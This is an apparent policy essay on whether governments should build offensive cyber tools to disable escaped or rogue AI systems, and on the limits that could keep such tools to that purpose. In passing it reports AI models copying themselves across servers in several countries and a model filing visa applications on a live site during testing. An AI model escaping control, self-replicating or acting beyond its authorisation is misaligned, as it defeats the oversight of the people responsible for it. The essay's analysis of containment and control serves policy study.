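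In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis for Commerce's letter plausible, although the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The legal case looked weaker after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence use by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners from all countries, and the letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models enabled. It is also doubtful that answering a customer's question exports a model, since the customer never receives the weights.

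The government may not have applied the power evenly. Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a "supply chain risk". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the designation followed Anthropic's refusal to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that a federal judge found it unconstitutional. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

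An executive order earlier in June had created a voluntary process for testing models before release, but Commerce acted before that process could start. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that certain American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 27 June and that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic added new filters and said it would give the government access to models before their release. A supporter could say the restrictions got a real weakness fixed, and a critic could say they forced concessions from a company the administration disliked.

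In this case officials extended a power with a narrow purpose to the whole world, based on one partner's report. But they faced strong checks. The company objected the same day, the press published the letter within four days, and a lawsuit followed within two weeks. A foreign laboratory targeted by a covert cyber operation has none of these protections, and may not know that anyone is sabotaging its training runs. Fear of retaliation might make officials more careful with a foreign laboratory than they were with Anthropic, but it would do little to restrain them if they expected to go undetected.

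### Who would hold the tools

A takedown tool would be easier to keep to one purpose if the people in charge of it had no other job, but in the United States they would almost certainly have several. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, and Cyber Command, which disrupts them. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that he has set up an AI task force across the two organisations. An officer from Cyber Command leads the task force, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. The task force's immediate job is to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on classified networks. A former deputy head of Cyber Command called AI essential to both offensive and defensive operations.

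The NSA also works to prevent AI accidents. It helped write the October practices on control incidents, and the June executive order made it one of three agencies responsible for classified tests of new models. Combining these jobs is useful because people who understand how AI agents escape are better able to stop one, but those people would also know where AI laboratories are weakest.

The White House has divided the wider work in a similar way. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October ("super intelligence" is now his administration's official term for any AI). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, will build the system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and other problems.

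Michael also promotes the military use of AI. Help Net Security quotes him saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era" about a Pentagon strategy that includes AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the task force must both keep America ahead in AI and examine how the government responds to incidents. Clayton says "the risk of not being first is high". If an official with both duties learns that a Chinese laboratory may have lost control of an AI system, that official has reason to want it shut down both for safety and to keep America ahead.

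The civilian agencies have less mixed roles, but they are either weaker or also have broad mandates. According to the Brennan Center's June analysis, CISA had lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration and still had no Senate-confirmed leader. The Justice Department's AI task force covers misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that if civilian agencies can't respond to an AI crisis, intelligence agencies or the military could become the easy fallback, and that national security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control.

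None of this means that Washington has given anyone the job of hacking rogue AI systems. The task force has mostly worked on getting companies to report incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the task force took up the subject after an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website during testing. Clayton publicly holds developers responsible. Speaking of AI products that hack websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The 12 November meeting was also about reporting, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

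The unit behind Operation Glowing Symphony is better evidence that an organisation can turn an emergency mission into a standing one. Cyber Command created Joint Task Force Ares in 2016 to fight the Islamic State online. In 2021 the command was shifting the unit towards competition with major powers, particularly in the Indo-Pacific region, which includes China. This was not improper. The Islamic State was much weaker, the unit's staff knew how to disrupt services on foreign servers, and the command had a more pressing use for them. No public evidence shows that the unit reused the same exploits or access against China. A team built to disable rogue AI would face the same pressure to take on other targets when there was no rogue AI to fight.

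### The cybersecurity dilemma

A rival may start preparing to be sabotaged long before anyone decides to sabotage it. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in response even though nobody wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

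Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, applied this idea to hacking in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. States break into foreign networks to prepare attacks, but also for defensive reasons, such as finding out what a rival's hackers are planning. A state that discovers an intruder can't be sure which purpose the intruder has, or that the purpose won't change. The safest response is to assume the worst, and often to break into the other side's networks in return.

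One of Buchanan's examples comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA broke into machines used by Chinese military hackers and learned about their methods and targets, which helped protect American networks. Beijing would have struggled to distinguish that operation from preparation for an attack.

American officials have made a similar judgement about Chinese access. In February 2024 they announced that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services, because the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. The American conclusion is probably right, but officials had to infer the hackers' intentions from which networks they had entered and how they behaved there. Chinese engineers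 who found American access in an AI data centre would have to reason in the same way. They might also suspect espionage, because an AI data centre is worth spying on, but they would be least likely to think of an unused tool for stopping escaped AI.

An agency could cause this reaction even if it tried to stay away from rival projects. Take the earlier example of an agency with hidden access to 20 of 400 data centres, and suppose that each one has a 5% chance of also hosting AI work for a rival state:

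chance that at least one of the 20 hosts such work = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The rival then has to decide how to respond. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the access is for sabotage, *L* the loss if it ignores real sabotage, and *K* the cost of reacting to something harmless. Reacting is the better choice if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *K*

If *L* is 20 times *K*, the rival should react whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the United States promised to use the access only in emergencies, it would have to persuade Beijing that the chance of sabotage was below 5%, while well-known Americans were publicly recommending sabotage. The ratio is invented, but a government that regards AI as vital to its survival might choose a higher one.

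A government can respond to an intrusion without going to war. After finding Volt Typhoon, the United States issued public warnings and removed malware from the routers the hackers used, but it did not retaliate with force. A rival that found hidden access would more likely expel the intruder, move its AI work to an isolated site and seek access to American data centres. The dilemma therefore gives more reason to expect growing mistrust and more intrusions than a sudden conflict. This would still be a serious problem, because stopping an AI system that spreads across borders may require the two governments to work together.

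### What a new mission would add to existing tools

Supporters of the capability can answer that major states already have tools like these. They can cite Glowing Symphony, Volt Typhoon and ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's plan for self-spreading AI agents. They can also argue that states would keep these tools even if no rogue-AI mission were created, and that a government that wanted to sabotage a rival's laboratory would not wait for permission to fight rogue AI.

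This is a good answer to the claim that the mission would create the danger, but it is less convincing as an argument that the mission would add nothing to that danger. A mission also determines which networks people study, how much they can spend and who has to approve an operation.

A mission to disable rogue AI would first change which systems an agency targets. Spies and soldiers already have reasons to enter a rival's military networks and power grid. This mission would add commercial data centres, including those in neutral and friendly countries, and the software that manages AI servers. An agency might study a few such sites anyway, but the mission would require it to study many more.

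It would also need a larger budget, and one with no natural limit. With 20 access points and a loss of 5% a month, the agency would have to replace about 12 a year. If it wanted to cover half of the 400 data centres:

200 × 5% × 12 = 120 new intrusions a year

That would only keep coverage constant. A year without an escaped AI would not show that the agency had enough access, and a single escape would be an argument for more access.

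Legitimacy may be the most valuable thing that the rogue-AI rationale adds to an offensive cyber programme. Legislators and allies who would never approve a programme to sabotage Chinese laboratories might approve one to stop runaway AI, because it sounds more like emergency response. If a rival then discovered the access to its systems, officials could say it was meant only for stopping rogue AI, which might be true but is also what a government planning sabotage would say.

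The mission would also strengthen the case for letting AI agents act without human approval. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, a model copied itself through servers in three further countries in under three hours, which leaves officials little time to deliberate. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command is already building AI agents to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". For now, humans check the agents' work. The Army's defensive Project Griffin is meant to respond to intruders automatically, within limits that a human operator sets. Speed is a much better reason for such autonomy at home than abroad, where a mistake could damage a rival's laboratory before any senior official knew of it.

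How much a takedown mission would add to a government's ability to attack rivals depends on the mission's size. A small team that enters a host only after a crisis has begun would add very little, but a permanent programme with advance access to hundreds of data centres would add a great deal, even in a country that already has a large cyber force.

### Dual use as a deliberate choice

Someone who accepts MAIM could even welcome a tool that works against both escaped systems and rivals, since it would be useful in an emergency and, if the threat of sabotage discourages reckless AI projects, as a deterrent too.

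An official who believes this should request the tool as a deterrent. The official would have to answer MAIM's critics, and evidence about escaped AI would give the request little support. A legislature that approved the tool for emergencies would not have agreed to threaten a nuclear-armed rival with it.

The two jobs also interfere with each other. Deterrence requires the rival to know about the threat, but a tool that relies on hidden access stops working if the rival finds and closes that access. States often partly avoid this problem by revealing that they have a capability but not how it works. The risk that using an exploit will expose it is harder to avoid. An agency reserving its best exploit for a rival's laboratory will hesitate to use it on a criminal's two rented servers, even though that is the kind of case that justified the request.

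Deterrence could also make real emergencies harder to detect. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the staff would be the first to know and the best placed to stop it. A prompt warning from them would give other countries time to protect their networks. But under MAIM, loss of control is grounds for sabotage, so a laboratory that expected its warning to provoke an attack would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

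## Limits that could keep the capability to its purpose

Limits on a takedown capability could help keep the peace and make foreign laboratories less afraid to report an escaped AI system. Eight are worth considering, in roughly the order a programme would meet them. Most could restrain officials who want to follow the rules, but a rival can rely only on those that someone outside the programme can check.

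### Asking the host first

Before breaking in, a government would have to ask the host to stop the system or let a government team do it. This would avoid a break-in at a lawful project whose owner would have explained the suspicious system. Asking takes time, so the terms should exist before a crisis. They should cover whom to call, what evidence the caller must supply, how soon the host must answer and what a visiting team may touch.

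The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, already provides some of the means for international cooperation by requiring its members to keep a contact point open at all hours, though Russia and China have not joined. In his article for CEPA, Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to adopt compatible procedures for containing AI systems and sharing information across borders, with help from NATO and the European Union.

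The cost of waiting depends on how fast the system copies itself. In the earlier estimate based on the self-replication experiments, the number of copies grew by a factor of 1 + *p* each hour. If the host takes four hours to answer, the number grows by:

1.33⁴ ≈ 3.1 times at a 33% success rate

1.06⁴ ≈ 1.3 times at a 6% success rate

After 12 hours the figures are about 31 and 2. A system that stays on two rented servers doesn't multiply, so the only harm from waiting is what it does to its victims in the meantime.

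A government could get around this limit by threatening to cut off a country's supply of chips until it says yes, or by treating silence as consent. An agreement should count silence as a refusal. Asking can also backfire, because a host who takes criminals' money may warn them, so the agreement should let investigators approach the host's government instead. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether this limit was followed, since the host knows whether anyone asked and can keep its own log of what a visiting team did.

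#### Hunt forward missions

Since 2018, US Cyber Command has sent "hunt forward" teams abroad, at the host country's invitation, to search government or other important networks for foreign intruders. The host chooses the networks, its staff work alongside the Americans, and it normally removes any intruder itself.

By March 2023 the command had counted 44 deployments to 22 countries, covering nearly 70 networks. In 2024 its commander told Congress that it had deployed 22 times to 17 countries in 2023. A team of about 40 people worked in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, and a mission to Lithuania in 2022 lasted three months.

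These missions show that many governments will let American military specialists into sensitive networks on agreed terms. They are weaker evidence that hosts would consent to an emergency takedown, because the invitations come from friendly governments rather than commercial data centres, and the work usually takes weeks or months.

The missions have also raised doubts among allies. General Aymeric Bonnemaison, then head of France's cyber command, told French legislators in late 2022 that he considered the American missions in eastern Europe fairly aggressive. A team looking for Russian malware in a ministry learns how the ministry's network works, and because Cyber Command also conducts offensive operations, the host has to trust the team to leave nothing behind. The public can't judge how often the missions succeed, because the command mostly publishes totals and selected findings, and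 it generally names a country only if its government agrees.

### Civilian authority and a warrant

If the host refuses, a civilian official would have to persuade a judge who has no part in the operation to issue a warrant, as investigators do under Rule 41. This stops an agency eager to use its tools from approving its own request. A warrant wouldn't make the operation lawful in the country where the server is, but it would restrain the government that carries it out.

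In the United States it is unclear who would lead the response to a large-scale AI cyberattack. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a short commentary by visiting fellow Andrew Faulhaber, imagines a 2030 attack by an unknown actor in which power and phone lines fail, airlines ground their flights and people can't get money from their banks. CISA would coordinate the civilian response, but Faulhaber says it lacks clear authority to direct other agencies. The group that would bring the agencies together is an informal forum.

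He proposes giving the lead agency more authority and creating a physical operations centre, since the attack might have disrupted digital communications. Officials from CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and local governments would work there together, which would help them share information. But these agencies would have different interests in a foreign data centre, so a response plan would still need to name the official who can request a takedown.

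Smith and colleagues report that the RAND players saw a similar gap. The players wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one. They were unsure whether the government should have its own experts to analyse a rogue model or rely on AI companies. The exercises and Faulhaber's commentary both support better planning, but neither shows that the plan should include breaking into foreign computers.

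British law offers a partial model for the warrant. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant for intelligence agencies to hack equipment, and a senior judge must approve it. In an urgent case, the agency can start before the judge approves, but the judge must decide within three working days. These warrants are for collecting information, so a takedown power would need its own law. A similar emergency rule would cause almost no delay, but a judge who reviews the case afterward can't undo the destruction of a rival's servers. The rule should therefore cover only reversible effects, such as blocking a machine's network connection.

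Judges can also approve bad applications, because they usually hear only the government's side. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A secret court had approved all four. An independent technical adviser could help a judge question a claim that a system is rogue. Baldoni similarly argues that officials need enough technical knowledge to judge what companies tell them, because otherwise public authority "exists only on paper".

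Outsiders could look at how many applications the court refuses or sends back. If it never refuses any, the applications may all be excellent, or the court may not be checking them properly.

### A written definition of the target

Players in the RAND exercises wanted rules of engagement for an attacker unlike any the United States had faced. Such rules would have to start by defining a target. One workable definition would require all of these conditions:

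- The system is breaking limits set by its operator, or is helping someone to commit a serious crime.
- It is causing deaths or major damage, or is about to.
- Its developer, its host and the courts can't stop it in time.
- No state claims the system as its own and says it is under control.

The last condition protects a rival national project, even one with an alarming purpose. It also rules out action against a system that has escaped inside a foreign state's laboratory if that state denies the escape. This is a serious limit, but probably worth accepting because a mistake there would be so dangerous.

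A state could abuse the condition by claiming a criminal group's system as its own. However, it would then accept responsibility for the system's attacks, and most governments that shelter criminals prefer to deny any connection with them.

Officials may stretch a definition once they have the power to act on it. In 2001 the US Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had harboured them. Later administrations extended this authority to "associated forces", a phrase that doesn't appear in the law, and used force against groups that had not existed in 2001. Outsiders can detect such stretching only if the government publishes the definition and enough about its targets to compare the two. A definition that expired every two years would at least force the legislature to reconsider it.

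Applying the definition takes little time, but gathering the evidence for it may take a lot. Before acting, officials would have to record whom they had asked and why a court order would come too late.

### No prepositioning in foreign AI developers' networks

Hidden access inside a foreign AI laboratory is the preparation that a rival would most reasonably mistake for planned sabotage. A ban on such access would remove that source of suspicion and, in most of the remaining cases, would do little to hinder a shutdown, since criminals and escaped systems are more likely to run on rented or hijacked machines. It would be a much greater hindrance if a system escaped its operators' control but stayed inside the laboratory that built it, because outsiders without prior access might need months to get in.

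An agency could technically comply with the ban by breaking into the systems of the laboratory's cloud provider, chip supplier or maintenance contractor instead. The ban would have to cover access through these companies too, but they serve many other customers, and intelligence agencies would object.

Espionage is a more basic problem. If the ban allows hidden access for spying, it is nearly worthless, because a government can later use the same access to deliver a destructive payload. If the ban also forbids spying, a government would have to ignore one of the most valuable intelligence targets in the world, and no major power is likely to accept that unless its rivals do the same.

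A 2015 agreement between the United States and China gives some idea of how such a ban might work. Both governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies for commercial advantage. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. In late 2018 a senior NSA official said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds.

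Private security firms could monitor a ban on entering AI laboratories in much the same way. They would miss some intruders and often find the others only months later. A rival could therefore learn that the ban had failed, but it couldn't be sure that it was working.

### Payloads tied to one system, with expiry and recall

A takedown payload can check that it is on the intended server, stop working after a set date and shut down on command. These features help prevent damage to other customers and keep the tool from running long after the crisis, though they restrict only the copy that contains them.

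An expiry date works well only if it comes soon. Stuxnet spread far beyond its target long before its own expiry date. But Gruetzemacher warns that a payload that expires too soon may release the rogue system before the authorities have neutralised it. A reasonable compromise would let the tool enter new machines for only a few hours, but keep its block on any machine already identified as rogue until an official lifted it.

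Recall gets harder as a tool spreads. Suppose that each copy has an independent 99% chance of receiving and obeying the order to stop:

2 copies: 0.99² ≈ 98% chance that both stop

500 copies: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% chance that all of them stop

With 500 copies, about five would keep running on average. An automatic expiry date would help with those five if the clock and expiry code still worked.

Some useful tasks require more than a narrow payload. The RAND players thought capturing versions of the rogue model for study would be valuable. A payload that copies weights out of a foreign data centre could also steal a rival's model, so officials should need separate approval for that function.

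The host or a security firm could examine a recovered copy of the tool to see which checks it contained, unless the tool had deleted itself. Encryption tied to the intended server would also prevent them from checking what the payload would have done. A government could deposit the source code and the key with the court that issued the warrant, and an independent expert could inspect them afterwards.

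### Custody outside the military commands

Keeping the tools in a civilian agency would make it harder for a commander planning a conflict with a rival to use them. The US government once did this with nuclear weapons. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the stockpile from 1947, and in 1948 President Truman rejected the military's request to take it over. In 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine bombs to the Air Force. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency the military held most of the stockpile, largely because commanders wanted the weapons ready for immediate use.

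Civilian custody of cyber tools could erode for the same reason, and the erosion would be harder to detect than with bombs, which inspectors can count. Nobody can prove that an agency hasn't shared a copy of a program. Staff might also move between the civilian team and Cyber Command, taking their knowledge with them. Auditors could look for signs of erosion such as shared budgets, borrowed personnel and joint contracts, but these wouldn't reveal every copy.

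Exploits can also be stolen. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit widely attributed to the NSA. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Giving powerful exploits to a second agency would create another place to steal them from. A civilian takedown team that relied on published flaws, and on passwords it obtained after a crisis began, would have much less worth stealing.

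This limit would slow a civilian team more than it may appear to. The team couldn't use a military unit's existing access without weakening the separation, and it would have to compete with Cyber Command, the NSA and AI companies for the same small group of specialists.

### Notice to the affected state

When a government takes down a system in another country, it should tell that country's government which machine it entered, why, and how to reverse the effect. The other government is then less likely to mistake the operation for the start of an attack. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily misinterpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

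Advance notice may let the host move the system or fix the flaw that the government planned to use. Notice given as the operation begins causes almost no delay, though it may still reveal the exploit. It is probably the better choice when officials have already failed to get the host's consent and have reason to distrust the local authorities. A government could also send a notice too vague for the recipient to check, or use one as cover for sabotage. The recipient is well placed to detect this because it can compare the notice with what happened on its own machines.

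#### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could carry such notices. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes difficult earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally regards American proposals for restrictions as a trap. But in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

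*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' short official announcements. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI means "super intelligence"). China's State Council announced the same thing for "AI incidents". Each side also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November.

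Neither side has published a list of the incidents that the channel covers. The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, but the White House text specified neither the types of incident nor the agencies that would run the channel. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

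Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's report that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. The day after the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating.

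The United States and China will have to settle when to use their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an alert could follow when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

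Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

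Even a well-run channel might not cover takedowns. The public statements concern alerts about dangerous AI incidents, and none commits either government to disclose that it has entered a server on the other's territory. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A military line could carry notice of a takedown, but using one might make a civilian operation look military.

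A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Players in all four RAND sessions wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before a crisis, partly so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. If the two governments announced regular test messages and joint exercises, outsiders would have some evidence that the channel worked.

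### Reports to the legislature and publication afterwards

Reports to legislators make it harder for a programme to shift from targeting criminals' servers to targeting a rival's laboratories without any elected official knowing. American law already requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional armed services committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. That rule wouldn't automatically cover a civilian team. If a legislature moved the tools from the military to such a team without passing an equivalent rule, it could know less about how officials used them.

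A useful report would identify the target, the evidence that it was rogue, the people whom officials had asked to stop it and the damage to anyone else. Officials could publish most of this a few months after an operation, leaving out the exploit. Reporting afterwards would not slow the operation, but it may limit which systems the government can reach in future, because criminals can learn from published details and a friendly government may not want voters to know that it helped.

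Accurate reports can also leave out the most important figure. The US government has a process for deciding whether to tell companies about software flaws it discovers or keep them for its own use. It reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, but didn't say how many it had kept. A takedown programme could similarly publish its successful operations against criminals and classify the others. Hosts and security firms would provide a partial check, since they might find intrusions missing from the published total.

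### Two proposals put through the limits

Suppose a legislature receives two proposals for disabling rogue AI systems. One is for a civilian team of 30 specialists who work only with the host's consent. The team has agreements with 40 governments and the largest cloud companies. It uses accounts the host creates, on machines the host names, while the host's staff watch.

The other proposal is for an autonomous agent that looks for copies of a rogue model, breaks into the machines that run them and erases the weights. It copies itself from network to network and across borders. A human approves its release but not each machine it enters.

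| Limit | Team working with consent | Autonomous agent | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's consent | Passes | Fails, because it enters without asking | Hours of waiting, and every host that refuses |
| Civilian authority and warrant | Passes, since a judge can name the site | Fails, because nobody can list its targets beforehand | Hours, or almost nothing if a judge reviews reversible steps afterwards |
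| Definition of the target | Passes if the team checks whose system it is | Fails in practice, because software makes the decision on each machine | Time to gather evidence, and systems that a state claims to control |
| No prepositioning | Passes | Uncertain, since it may follow a copy into a developer's network | Possibly months if the system is still inside a foreign laboratory |
| Payload, expiry and recall | Passes, using ordinary commands on named machines | Fails on recall once it has many copies | Reach against systems that keep moving |
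| Separate custody | Passes | Could pass | Any access that the military already has |
| Notice to the affected state | Passes, but the host's state may not be the only one affected | Fails unless it reports each border it crosses | Little speed, but possibly the exploit |
| Reports and publication | Passes, and the host has its own log | Could pass if it keeps complete records | No speed, but some secrecy |

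The team does well on this test, but consent doesn't protect everyone. A rival state might back a project on rented servers in a third country, as may happen with Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia. The host and the Malaysian government could both agree to a takedown, and the team would still be attacking a rival national project. A government could also invite the team to shut down an AI service that its political opponents run lawfully. The team therefore needs the definition and the warrant even when the host consents, and it may have to notify both the state that backs the system and the one where the servers are.

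The team's main weakness is that it depends on cooperation. It could help clean hijacked machines in willing countries, or help a foreign laboratory whose government admits it has lost control. It couldn't shut down a system whose host refuses, or one that criminals run on their own hardware in a country that shelters them, the cases that most clearly call for offensive tools.

The agent could in principle reach those criminals, but human approval would take away much of its speed. Suppose that it finds 600 machines in 40 countries and an official needs five minutes to check each one:

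600 × 5 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

Ten officials working at once could finish in five hours. At the 33% copying rate from the earlier estimate, the rogue system could have more than quadrupled by then. Approving whole groups of machines would be faster, but the officials would be relying on the agent to group the machines correctly.

Notifying other governments would be just as difficult. If the agent crossed six borders in an hour, its operators would have to tell six governments what it was doing before they had confirmed its targets. An agent designed to stay quiet and delete itself, like the one in the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme, would leave its operators with very little to report.

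Military researchers have proposed a defensive agent that would enter only machines whose owners had agreed in advance. With the same restriction, the agent could meet most of the limits, but it would lose the reach that distinguished it from the team.
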